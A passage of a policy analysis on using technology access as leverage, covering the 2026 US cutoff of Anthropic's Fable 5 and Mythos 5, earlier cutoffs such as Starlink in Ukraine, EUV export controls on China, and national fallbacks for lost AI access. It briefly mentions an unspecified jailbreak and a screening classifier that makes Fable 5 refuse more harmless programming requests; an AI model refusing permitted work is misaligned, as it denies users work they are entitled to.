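Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily. On 26 June, two weeks after the order, Lutnick sent a second letter that exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, "certain trusted partners" and those partners' foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The approved partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

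The version with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes sense because the government could go through a short list of organisations one by one, but could not do the same for the public.

The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. News reports differ on the date because some use the day the controls were lifted and others the day access was restored. On 30 June Anthropic promised to restore cloud customers' access as quickly as possible, and GovCon Wire's *Anthropic Restores Access to Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* reports that the return announced the next day included cloud services. After the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government about giving Mythos 5 to more of its domestic and foreign partners.

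In the meantime, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless programming requests. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

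The cutoff therefore seems to have worked as leverage over Anthropic, since the government had demanded a repair and withdrew the order once it had one. How much it achieved is unclear, because some of Anthropic's promises continued things it was already doing, and the two sides disagree about whether it had ever refused to fix the jailbreak. Foreign users bore much of the loss, although the dispute was between the US government and Anthropic.

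### Allies ask to be let back in

According to Woodward and Rogoyski, French President Emmanuel Macron publicly warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister and a candidate for president, called the order a wake-up call. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that British researchers had been studying the model and British companies testing it. He said British hospitals had been piloting it but no longer were.

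When G7 leaders met a few days after the order, allied leaders reportedly discussed a trusted-partner channel that would restore access for vetted governments and companies. EU officials later made a similar request. Chavez concludes that at such moments allies want access to American AI rather than independence from it. That seems a fair reading of their first response, but the outage lasted less than three weeks, which gave them little time to do more than ask for access.

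It isn't clear that asking helped. The first exemption went to American organisations, and four days later the government lifted the controls for everyone. On 9 July, Chavez still described the trusted-partner channel as something the United States could offer. The European Commission had proposed its own measures for technological sovereignty before 12 June, so the order did not prompt them, though it may have strengthened the case for them.

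The order was a security measure, and the United States asked nothing of its allies. A state that uses a cutoff to coerce someone has to tell the target how to end it, and France and Britain could have done nothing to get Fable 5 back. The episode shows that the United States can cut off its allies' access to a leading model within hours, but it is much weaker evidence that an ally would change its policy to keep that access.

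Critics in Washington thought the order would damage American business. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, told Axios that the order showed the strategy behind the administration's programme to promote American AI exports was "no longer relevant" to decision makers (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). A commentary from CEPA, a Washington think tank, claims that European and Asian customers are now looking for less erratic suppliers. These fears are plausible, but neither critic gives figures on customers who left. The order hurt Anthropic most directly, because the company couldn't sell its best model just after filing to list its shares on the stock market.

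Other developers have since accepted more government control. On 26 June, one announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Woodward and Rogoyski write that by August leading developers had reportedly given the government a right to approve customers for their most advanced systems. Vetting customers in advance might make a future cutoff more selective, because the developer would already know who its customers were.

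The law was hardly clearer by December 2026. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued in June, arguing among other things that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers, but once the controls ended, it had much less to sue over. The department's November decisions on model weights and rented chips did not settle whether answering a foreigner's question counts as an export. To repeat what it did in June, the government would probably have to send another letter and face the same doubts about its authority.

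Chavez proposes that the United States commit to cutting off trusted partners only for specific reasons, such as sanctions evasion or a serious security breach, and normally only after giving them notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the concern is what a model can do rather than who is using it, he says the government should choose the narrowest restriction that addresses that concern. Essential services such as health care should keep running in any case. Under such rules, Washington might still have restricted Fable 5 in June, but it would have had to explain why the restriction needed to cover every ally.

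### Email, satellite internet and intelligence

In three earlier cases the person or country that lost access was easier to identify.

| Case | Who lost access | What the sender wanted | What it got | Cost to the sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | All users | A repair by Anthropic; nothing from allies | A new safeguard and closer cooperation from Anthropic | Doubts about American AI; lost sales for Anthropic |
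| International Criminal Court email, 2025 | The court's chief prosecutor | An end to the case against Israel's leaders | Nothing | The court decided to replace Microsoft software |
| Starlink in Ukraine, from 2022 | Ukrainian forces, in some places and for some uses | Limits on how Ukraine used the service | The limits themselves, but no political concession | European interest in rival networks |
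| US intelligence for Ukraine, March 2025 | Ukraine's government and armed forces | Ukraine's cooperation in peace talks | Ukraine's conditional acceptance of a ceasefire | Allied doubts about American support |

In February 2025 the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, over the court's arrest warrant for Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. By May, Khan had reportedly lost access to his email account, which Microsoft hosted, and moved to a Swiss provider.

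It is still unclear who disconnected Khan. Microsoft told the British Parliament that the court had made the decision. Chavez writes that the company later corrected this testimony as inaccurate, after reports that it had warned the court to cut Khan off or lose the service entirely. If those reports are right, the sanction against Khan put the whole court's email at risk.

The court did not give way. In July 2025 its judges refused an Israeli request to withdraw the warrant, and that summer the United States sanctioned several more of the court's officials, a sign that the first sanctions had not worked. Later in the year the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package. Losing an email account is inconvenient, but other companies sell email, and the court would have lost much of its authority if it had abandoned the warrant.

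The Swiss bank MBaer had no such alternative. In February 2026 the US Treasury proposed to cut it off from the American financial system. Chavez reports that the next day the bank dropped its appeal against a Swiss order revoking its licence and went into liquidation. The Treasury never finalised the measure. MBaer was already in trouble at home, so the threat may only have hastened its closure, but a bank that expects to lose access to dollars can't easily find another source.

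**Starlink in Ukraine.** The Ukrainian army has relied on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, since the first weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. That September, Ukraine wanted to attack the Russian fleet in Crimea with explosive sea drones that used Starlink. Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, refused to provide coverage there and later said he had not wanted the company to be complicit in a major escalation. His biographer Walter Isaacson first wrote that Musk had switched off working coverage, then corrected this to say Musk had refused a request to switch it on.

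Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered Starlink service shut off over parts of southern and eastern Ukraine during a Ukrainian offensive in September 2022, and that at least a hundred terminals lost their connection. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. In February 2023, its president, Gwynne Shotwell, had acknowledged a different restriction, saying the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine from using Starlink to control drones.

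In each of these cases, SpaceX wanted to stop Ukraine from using the service in certain ways and could do so directly. It was not bargaining, so this was denial rather than coercion. The Ukrainian government also could not negotiate with Washington over a private company's decision.

The risk of a cutoff later prompted interest in alternatives to Starlink. In March 2025 Musk wrote that Ukraine's whole front line would collapse if he turned Starlink off, but that he would never do it. Poland, which pays for many of the terminals, replied that it would look for other suppliers if SpaceX proved unreliable. Shares in Eutelsat, the French owner of a smaller rival network, more than tripled that month as investors bet that European governments would pay for an alternative.

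**American intelligence for Ukraine.** The pause in American intelligence sharing in March 2025 comes closest to coercion. On 28 February, President Volodymyr Zelensky and President Trump quarrelled publicly at the White House, and Zelensky left without signing a planned agreement on Ukrainian minerals. Trump suspended military aid on 3 March. Two days later, CIA director John Ratcliffe confirmed that the United States had also paused intelligence sharing. On 7 March, the satellite company Maxar confirmed that the US government had suspended Ukrainian accounts in its programme for supplying commercial satellite images.

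The pause was fairly clearly meant to pressure Ukraine. Keith Kellogg, Trump's envoy for Ukraine, compared it to hitting a mule across the nose to get its attention. On 11 March the two governments met in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, and issued a joint statement. In it, Ukraine said it was ready to accept an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire if Russia did the same, and the United States promised to lift the intelligence pause immediately and resume military aid.

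Ukraine had made a real concession. It had long insisted on security guarantees before any ceasefire, and a week earlier it had offered only a truce in the air and at sea. But the loss of intelligence probably did not produce this concession by itself. Zelensky offered the partial truce on 4 March, after the suspension of military aid but a day before Ratcliffe confirmed the intelligence pause. In the same message he called the White House quarrel regrettable and said he was ready to sign the minerals agreement. That agreement isn't good evidence that the cutoff coerced Ukraine either, since he had gone to Washington to sign it before aid or intelligence was suspended.

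The step from a partial truce to a full ceasefire came while the intelligence was cut off. Ukraine was also without new American weapons and feared losing American support altogether, so nobody can isolate the effect of any one pressure. The loss of intelligence probably added urgency, because stored weapons last for weeks or months, while a missile warning is useful only while the missile is approaching. During those days, Russian forces also retook most of the land Ukraine held in Russia's Kursk region. It is hard to say how much the missing intelligence contributed, since the Russians had already been attacking Ukraine's supply roads there for weeks.

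The concession also committed Ukraine to less than it seemed to, because Ukraine had to stop fighting only if Russia did too, and Russia did not accept the proposal. By agreeing, Ukraine regained access to the intelligence it had lost and left Russia to explain its refusal.

The pause in intelligence sharing harmed the United States mainly by reducing its allies' trust. France said it was continuing to share its own intelligence with Ukraine, and politicians in several allied countries began to ask whether the United States could disable the F-35 fighters their countries had bought.

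## Why are advanced chipmaking machines slow to replace, and what has denying them to China done?

Everyone who lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026 regained it in under three weeks. By contrast, the Dutch government, under American pressure, has refused since 2019 to let ASML export extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to China. Seven years later, there is no public sign that any Chinese company makes chips with an EUV machine, whether imported or built in China.

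### How an EUV machine works

A lithography machine shines light through or off a patterned plate, called a mask, and shrinks the image onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of the company's annual report for 2025, gives the standard formula for the smallest feature a machine can print:

smallest feature = k₁ × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) describes how well the optics gather and focus it, and k₁ reflects how well the chipmaker has tuned the process. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres. These immersion machines keep a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the NA to about 1.35. A standard EUV machine uses light of 13.5 nanometres and has an NA of 0.33. With k₁ at 0.3, the limit is about 43 nanometres for DUV and 12 for EUV.

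No ordinary lamp or laser gives off bright light at 13.5 nanometres, so the machine makes it from tin:

1. A nozzle fires tiny droplets of molten tin into a vacuum chamber, 50,000 of them a second.
2. A laser hits each droplet twice. The first pulse flattens it, and the second heats it to about 220,000 degrees Celsius. The tin becomes a plasma, which gives off light at the right wavelength.
3. A curved mirror collects the light and sends it towards the mask, which carries the pattern for one layer of the chip.
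4. The mask reflects the light, and further mirrors shrink the pattern and focus it on the wafer.
5. The machine moves the wafer slightly and prints the same layer of the next chip.

Other equipment then washes and etches the wafer, and the factory repeats the cycle for every layer. A wafer can take up to six months to finish.

The mirrors are as hard to get right as the tin. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine uses mirrors instead of lenses and keeps the light in a vacuum. Dylan, who used to lead policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, explains in *Challenges to Chokepoints* that each mirror has hundreds of layers, each only nanometres thick. Even a very good mirror reflects only about 70% of the light. After ten reflections, about 3% (0.7¹⁰) is left, so the source has to be extremely bright for the machine to print wafers at a useful speed. ASML's current standard model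 prints about 220 an hour.

### Why nobody else makes one

The hardest parts of an EUV machine to make come from companies that, like ASML, have no equal. Trumpf, a German firm, makes the laser, and Cymer, a Californian company that ASML owns, builds the light source around it. Carl Zeiss SMT, also German, is the only supplier of the optics, and ASML tells its investors that it would effectively have to stop doing business if Zeiss stopped working with it. Copying an EUV machine therefore means copying the work of several companies, and ASML has about 5,100 suppliers in all.

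Much of the necessary knowledge isn't in any blueprint. Dylan gives the example of replacing the wiring around the nozzle that fires the tin, which engineers have to learn by doing. ASML says engineers with the right expertise are scarce and usually can't be hired from other industries, and that its staff need longer to learn as the machines grow more complex. Even ASML has trouble retaining this knowledge. To keep a model from the early 1990s in service, it has had to recover old documentation and reverse-engineer parts, partly because the engineers who understood them are retiring.

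EUV lithography took more than two decades to develop. American government laboratories worked on it until Congress cut the funding in 1996, and Intel then set up a consortium to continue the work. ASML and Zeiss started their own in 1998, and the two consortia merged a year later. Trade tensions with Japan kept out the Japanese lithography companies Nikon and Canon. In 2001 ASML bought Silicon Valley Group, the leading American lithography company, which left ASML as the only manufacturer with access to the American patents. ASML introduced its standard EUV range in 2013 but shipped the first machine for high-volume production only in 2018. Estimates of the total research cost run to tens of billions of dollars.

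A rival could try to avoid EUV light. Canon has worked for years on nanoimprint, which stamps the pattern onto the wafer. The stamps have to carry tiny features without wearing down, and nobody has yet done this well enough to replace EUV for the most advanced chips.

### How many machines there are

In spring 2026 ASML told American officials that it had made 340 EUV machines, of which 314 were in use and 26 had been decommissioned. ASML's *Financial performance* counts 48 EUV machines in 2025, including four of a new type with a higher numerical aperture, and 44 in 2024. Those two years account for about a quarter of all the EUV machines ever made. Dylan's figure of around 70 a year is too high for 2025.

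It is more accurate for 2026. DonanımHaber's *Çip devi ASML'nin gelirleri rekor kırıyor* (2026) reports that ASML expects to make about 65 standard machines in 2026, up from 44 in 2025, and calculates from the company's plans that it could make about 85 in 2027 and 110 in 2028. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026), demand will still exceed supply in both years. Even with its design, suppliers and staff in place, ASML needs three years to go from 44 machines a year to about 110, and a newcomer would have to start without any of them.

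### Servicing and spare parts

Lithography machines last a long time, but only if they are maintained. About 95% of the systems ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use.

EUV machines need constant attention from ASML's engineers, who work inside customers' factories, and the company also monitors the machines online. Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute report in *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) that immersion DUV machines need specialised maintenance roughly every six months, which ASML often does on-site in China. They want the United States and its allies to stop this servicing, since China's existing machines could otherwise run indefinitely. They don't estimate how soon the machines would fail without it.

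Withdrawing service from China's DUV machines would probably reduce its chip output gradually, starting with the worst-maintained factories, and would push Chinese engineers to learn the work. Chinese chipmakers own hundreds of these machines and could strip some for parts. They could also train their own engineers, and DUV machines are older and better understood than EUV machines. ASML warns investors that customers may do more servicing themselves or find other firms to do it.

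Servicing and upgrades also brought ASML €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of its sales. The seller of a machine keeps some influence over the buyer for decades, but would lose income from that buyer by using it.

### Making advanced chips without EUV

Chinese chipmakers can make fairly advanced chips with immersion DUV machines by printing a single layer in several exposures, a technique called multi-patterning. Suppose a machine can print lines no closer together than 80 nanometres, but the design needs them 40 nanometres apart. The chipmaker can print every other line, shift the pattern by 40 nanometres, and print the missing lines in the gaps.

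If the second exposure lands a few nanometres out of line with the first, the circuit may not work. The Dutch export rules therefore sort DUV machines by how accurately they align one pattern over another. Since 2023, exporters have needed a licence for immersion machines with an alignment error of at most 1.5 nanometres, and since September 2024 for those with an error of up to 2.4 nanometres.

The technique is not secret. TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips with DUV machines in 2018, before it switched to EUV. ("7-nanometre" is the trade name of a chip generation and no longer refers to the size of any particular part of the chip.) SMIC, China's largest foundry, was selling 7-nanometre chips by 2022.

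Extra DUV exposures take time, and each one can ruin the chip. A 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and Fedasiuk and Torres write that about a dozen of the layers need two to four DUV exposures each. Even a small error rate adds up over that many exposures. If each exposure left 98% of the chips intact, to take an invented figure, 12 exposures would leave 78% of them (0.98¹²) and 48 would leave only 38%.

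Fedasiuk and Torres cite estimates that SMIC's next-generation 5-nanometre process is 40 to 50% more expensive than TSMC's equivalent and that as few as 20% of its chips work. The 40 to 50% probably refers to the price or cost of a wafer, because the low yield alone would raise the cost of a working chip by much more. If 80% of TSMC's chips work and 20% of SMIC's do, SMIC has to process four times as many wafers to get the same number of working chips, which would make each one four times as expensive even if the wafers cost the same. The extra cost per working chip would then be several times larger than 40 to 50%, and a company would accept it only if it couldn't buy from TSMC or if the government were paying.

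### The rush to buy DUV machines

Chinese companies bought many immersion machines while they still could. Dylan puts their share of ASML's immersion sales at 26% in 2022, 45% in 2023 and 70% in 2024. China's share of ASML's whole business is smaller, and published figures differ depending on whether they include servicing. ICTbusiness' *ASML Expects Orders to Surge in 2026* counts only machines, as does the forecast by ASML's finance chief in Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is ‘Pretty Low’* (2026).

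| China's share of ASML's sales of | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV machines | 26% | 45% | 70% | – | – | Dylan |
| All machines | – | – | 41% | 33% | about 20% (forecast) | ICTbusiness; Asianet Newsable |
| Machines, servicing and upgrades | – | – | 36.1% | 29.1% | – | ASML |

China's spending with ASML fell only from about €10.2 billion to €9.5 billion in 2025. Its share of ASML's sales fell more steeply because the company's total sales grew by 15.6%.

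The controls caused part of the rush. The United States restricted its own chipmaking equipment in October 2022, but the Dutch rules on immersion machines followed in stages in 2023 and 2024, after long negotiations between the two governments, so Chinese buyers had warning. ASML reportedly shipped 21 DUV machines to China in October 2023 and another 16 in November, shortly before the Dutch government revoked licences for two of the more advanced models. When a machine lasts 30 years, advance warning can defeat much of a control's purpose, because the target can stockpile machines before the control takes effect.

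Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese companies bought about 90 immersion machines in 2024. Chiu (2026), in *Washington’s Overlooked Leverage Over China’s Chip Ambitions*, estimates that China relies on 343 DUV machines for advanced chipmaking.

### China's own lithography machines

China is trying to replace both kinds of machine. It is much closer to succeeding with immersion DUV, which ASML has dominated for two decades.

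In July 2026 a state-backed company, Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, began producing immersion machines for Chinese chipmakers. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reports that the company plans to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The machines need more testing and are far from matching ASML's. The first customers are the foundries SMIC and Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. ASML's shares fell by more than 7% on the day the news reached the market.

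The news came a month after the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that China would not make such machines on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s. Five machines that still need testing are not commercial scale. ASML sold 45 immersion machines in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice what Aishengna plans for the whole of 2027, and in late October Chiu still described the Chinese machines as not ready for production. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) presents the news as an embarrassment for the forecasters, which it may become but is not yet.

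In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team of former ASML engineers had completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025 and was testing it in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. The machine had not yet made a working chip, and the Chinese government wanted it to do so by 2028.

Most industry experts think that date is unrealistic and that China may need another decade for a fully functional machine, according to Hindustan Times' *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?* (2026), an article from The Economist. They concede that the project is moving faster than they had expected. Their doubts fit ASML's own experience, as the company took five years to get from its first standard EUV range to a machine for high-volume production, with help from Zeiss and Trumpf. But the Shenzhen team knows that the design works, and its members have worked on the original. A government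 that cares more about security than profit could also accept a slow, unreliable machine that no commercial chipmaker would buy.

In April 2026 US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick asked ASML's leaders whether one of their EUV machines could have reached China. ASML replied with a document titled "No Indication of Any ASML EUV System in China". Jacobs's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* relays Bloomberg's account of the document. ASML says it automatically detects when a machine loses its connection, and that customers can't move one without the company's help.

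American officials have not shown any proof. They said anonymously that they had evidence that ASML had sent Chinese customers special transport equipment and other components for use with EUV machines, but they declined to provide documents. ASML denies this too. People who know about the allegation told The Economist it was "unverified" yet "not unfounded".

It seems very unlikely that China has a whole EUV machine, which is the size of a school bus and whose disappearance ASML would have to overlook, but some experts think parts could have reached China through ASML's suppliers or other firms. The 26 decommissioned machines would be the obvious place to look, since an alarm for lost connections presumably doesn't help with a machine that is no longer running, but ASML says it knows where all of those are too. Even if China did have an EUV machine, it would have no ASML engineers to maintain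 it, so it would be more useful to people trying to copy it than to a chip factory.

### Chips are easier to smuggle and go out of date sooner

The United States also withholds advanced AI chips from China, which works differently from withholding chipmaking machines. Data-centre owners usually write off AI chips over five or six years, and a faster generation appears every year or two, so a company that can't buy new chips falls behind quickly. If the ban ends, it can also catch up quickly, since it only has to install the chips it buys.

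The American government has changed its mind about this more than once. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China, by requiring a licence. In July it said it would grant licences, and in August it agreed to take 15% of Nvidia's revenue from the sales. By then China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over the alleged back doors, and Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip.

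In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, which has nearly seven times the processing power of the H20 by the measure used in US export rules. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls the combination of looser controls and a 25% tariff on the chips erratic and says it leaves allies unable to plan. Dutch officials complain that the United States was asking the Netherlands to withhold old machines while letting China buy the H200, which can only be made with some of the latest EUV machines.

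A batch of H200s gives a Chinese developer computing power for a few years, while an EUV machine would give a Chinese factory the means to make such chips for decades, though it would need many other tools as well. If the United States regrets selling the chips, it can stop and wait for them to go out of date.

Chips are also easy to smuggle because they are small and look much alike. Chatham House describes smuggling as reportedly widespread, with Malaysia and Singapore allegedly serving as grey markets, but gives no quantities. A control on a few dozen machines a year, each installed by its manufacturer, is much easier to enforce.

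### How many AI chips China makes

Good public figures on Chinese production are scarce. The best available come from Fedasiuk and Torres, who want tighter controls and so have a reason to stress China's potential. They report that Huawei, China's largest AI chip designer, shipped 800,000 AI chips in 2025. Most contained dies (pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) that TSMC had made and Huawei had stockpiled before American restrictions took effect, so the 2025 total is a poor measure of what China can make on its own.

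Huawei's target for 2026 is 1.6 million dies, increasingly from Chinese factories. Actual output may differ, and the number of finished chips would be lower because some AI chips combine two dies. Fedasiuk and Torres put China's overall capacity at 1 to 2% of that of the American-led chip industry.

They also argue that China's DUV machines can easily print what Huawei needs, and a rough calculation supports them. A wafer holds about 60 dies of the largest size that a lithography machine can print. If only 20% work, Huawei gets 12 working dies from each wafer and needs about 133,000 wafers to reach its target. At 100 exposures per wafer, that is about 13 million exposures. One immersion machine can do at most 2.4 million a year, so of the hundreds China has, six would be enough at full speed, or 17 at a third of full speed.

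SMIC also uses those machines for phone chips and other products, but the gap is so wide that a shortage of DUV machines can hardly be holding Huawei back. The more likely limits are the share of chips that work, the supply of high-bandwidth memory, and packaging. A ban on further DUV sales is therefore less likely to bring quick results. It would matter more in a few years if SMIC improved its process and wanted to expand.

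### Did the controls buy time or speed up substitution?

Supporters of the controls say they have delayed China's chipmaking by years. The comparison between SMIC and TSMC is good evidence for this. SMIC ordered an EUV machine from ASML in 2018 but never received it. It reached the 7-nanometre generation in 2022, four years after TSMC, and neither company needed EUV to get there. TSMC moved to 5 nanometres in 2020 using EUV machines, while SMIC was still developing its 5-nanometre process in April 2026. The gap had grown from four years to at least six at the point where EUV becomes important. American restrictions on other equipment also held SMIC back, so the lack of EUV machines doesn't explain the whole delay.

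Critics reply that China has adapted. Chatham House cites the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which released highly competitive models for far less money than its American rivals by using computing power more efficiently. In Akimitsu's sample, Chinese organisations released more leading models than American ones in 2025. If the aim was to keep China from building good models, denying it machines has failed so far. But Chatham House accepts that the controls limit how much computing power Chinese companies have. Fedasiuk and Torres think the shortage hurts most when Chinese companies try to serve their models to customers around the world, which takes far more chips than releasing a model does.

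Another objection is that the controls gave China a reason to build its own machines. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, partly agrees. He told investors in October 2026 that losing access to ASML's tools would give Chinese companies "a lot more motivation", but that they still had a very long way to go, according to Asianet Newsable. Both claims suit ASML, which wants to keep selling to China and wants its shareholders to believe that no rival is near. Fouquet also said that people had been predicting a Chinese competitor for 25 years. If so, the controls can't have created China's ambition, which is much older.

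The two sides are partly measuring different things. Consider a hypothetical case in which, without controls, Chinese chipmakers would have bought EUV machines from 2019 onwards, and China would have built its own only in 2040 because it had no urgent need to. With controls, they get no EUV machines until China builds its own in 2033. Both sides would then be right, because the controls would have delayed China's access by 14 years and brought forward its independence by seven. This result would please a government that wants to keep advanced chips from China for as long as possible, but not one that wants China to remain dependent on foreign suppliers.

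Chinese chipmakers' purchases are better evidence of the quality of Chinese machines than official announcements are. In 2024 they bought 70% of ASML's immersion machines, which suggests that they had no confidence in a Chinese alternative and preferred the foreign machine whenever they could get it. Aishengna will have succeeded on its merits if SMIC uses its machines for the most demanding layers, gets a similar share of working chips, and orders more while it can still buy from ASML. If SMIC does this only after a ban, Aishengna will owe its market to the ban.

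So far the evidence for delay is stronger than the evidence for substitution, especially for EUV. Substitution is a stronger argument for immersion DUV, where China now has a product and its chipmakers have good reason to tolerate its faults. For EUV, much depends on the prototype in Shenzhen. If it makes working chips in 2028, China will have gone without the technology for nine years after the Dutch government blocked it. If the sceptical experts are right that it will take another decade, the delay will be closer to 17 years.

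## What can a country fall back on when it loses access to a foreign AI model?

When Fable 5 went offline in June 2026, most of Anthropic's customers could carry on with one of its older models. A country that lost everything a developer offers could switch most quickly to another developer's closed model. Running an open-weight model on rented computers would take a little longer, and running it on computers in the country's own territory would take longer still. Training a national model would take the longest.

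In the table, the dollar figures come from Woodward and Rogoyski, and the times are rough estimates for an organisation that hasn't prepared.

| Fallback | Time | Cost | Dependence that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another closed model | Hours to weeks | Usage fees, plus the work of adapting software | The new developer and its government |
| Open-weight model on rented computers | Days to weeks | Rent, often below a closed model's fees | The computers' owner and its government |
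| Open-weight model on computers at home | About a year if the country has to buy the computers | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Suppliers of new chips and new models |
| Nationally trained model | A year or more | Single-digit millions to adapt an open-weight model; hundreds of millions or more to train a leading one | Suppliers of chips, and often foreign partners |

### Another closed model

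A simple program can switch to another closed model within a day because most developers' services work similarly. An organisation needs longer if it has tuned its instructions to the old model or has to test the new one before relying on it, as a hospital does.

Woodward and Rogoyski advise organisations to use at least two suppliers, preferably in different producing countries, and to test their fallbacks regularly. Chatham House suggests that governments set money aside and agree terms with substitute suppliers in advance. It warns that mixing American, Chinese and European suppliers requires skilled staff and may make all three sides suspicious.

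If the US government restricts every American supplier, the obvious alternative is a Chinese model. Woodward and Rogoyski cite the Sovereign AI Index, which the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published in April 2026. The index's 50 top-ranked models all came from the United States or China. A closed Chinese model would also let its developer read whatever foreign ministries and companies typed into it.

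### An open-weight model on rented computers

Many companies run published models on their own servers and charge for access. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of these companies, Fireworks, processes over 40 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. That is twice what OpenAI's service for software developers handled at the end of March 2026. A customer could quickly move a lot of work to such a host, though the hosts might run short of chips if a whole country did so at once.

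Price rarely stops a country from switching to an open-weight model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a report by the UK AI Security Institute, compares what a simulated cyberattack of 100 million tokens costs with different models. It cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At advertised prices, it would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with V4-Pro, from its competitor DeepSeek.

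The country still depends on the host and its government, and the model's developer may keep some influence too. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, requires any company that sells access to the model and takes in more than $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

### Sovereign clouds and the EU's proposed law

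The "sovereign" clouds that American companies sell abroad are meant to reduce this dependence on the host. Chavez distinguishes two American powers that worry foreign customers. The kill switch ends a service, and what he calls the long arm forces an American company to hand over data it holds abroad.

Sovereign clouds offer more protection against a foreign government's legal reach over data, because customers can hold their own encryption keys. But the data has to be decrypted for a model to process it. Confidential computing, which processes data in an isolated part of the chip that the cloud operator can't see into, partly solves this problem when a model is answering questions, but it works less well for training large models.

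A sovereign cloud can do little more than delay a cutoff of remote access. Microsoft has promised to challenge orders to suspend its European operations. A challenge might give customers time to leave, but Microsoft would have to obey the order if it lost.

In June 2026 the European Commission presented the Cloud and AI Development Act as part of a package on technological sovereignty. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said one aim of the package was that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems. The act would sort cloud and AI services into four levels of assurance. The lowest would require infrastructure in the EU, and the highest would require control of the whole supply chain without interference from outside the EU. Government agencies would have to use higher levels for more sensitive work, and sometimes replace a foreign service with a European one. In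 July the act was still a proposal and needed approval from the European Parliament and member governments to become law.

Chavez thinks the act would do little, because a European-owned cloud may still run on American chips, software and models. This seems too pessimistic about the kill switch. If a European company owns the servers and runs an open-weight model on them, the US government has no American operator it can order to shut them down immediately. His objection is much stronger if the cloud offers a closed American model, since the developer could still withdraw it.

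### An open-weight model on computers at home

A country that wants no foreign host needs its own computers, and the best open-weight models need a lot of them. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* puts the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro at about 5.6 terabytes, which is 2.8 trillion parameters at two bytes each. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, the weights still take up 1.4 terabytes. Moonshot, the developer, recommends running Kimi K3, which is the same size, on groups of at least 64 AI chips.

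Woodward and Rogoyski write that a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion, or $30,000 to $50,000 per chip. At that rate, a group of 64 chips would cost about $2 million to $3 million. A national service needs many such groups to answer many people at once, and $100 million would buy 30 to 50 of them. This is consistent with their estimate that a service covering government and critical infrastructure would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars.

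Smaller models are cheaper to run but noticeably worse. In a comparison by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. Mozilla campaigns for open models, so it had no reason to exaggerate this gap.

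Buying and installing the computers takes the most time. Britain increased its public AI computing capacity about tenfold within a year of publishing a plan in January 2025, which suggests that a rich country can add a lot of capacity in a year while suppliers are willing to sell. Suppliers might not be willing after a wider cutoff, so a country has to buy its chips beforehand. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) proposes that American allies stockpile them jointly.

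The owner also takes over work that a cloud company would otherwise do. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* lists infrastructure, security, software updates and legal compliance. But once the system works, nobody abroad can stop it with an order.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into an index of ability. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones on this index by an average of four months. The gap in scores is about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

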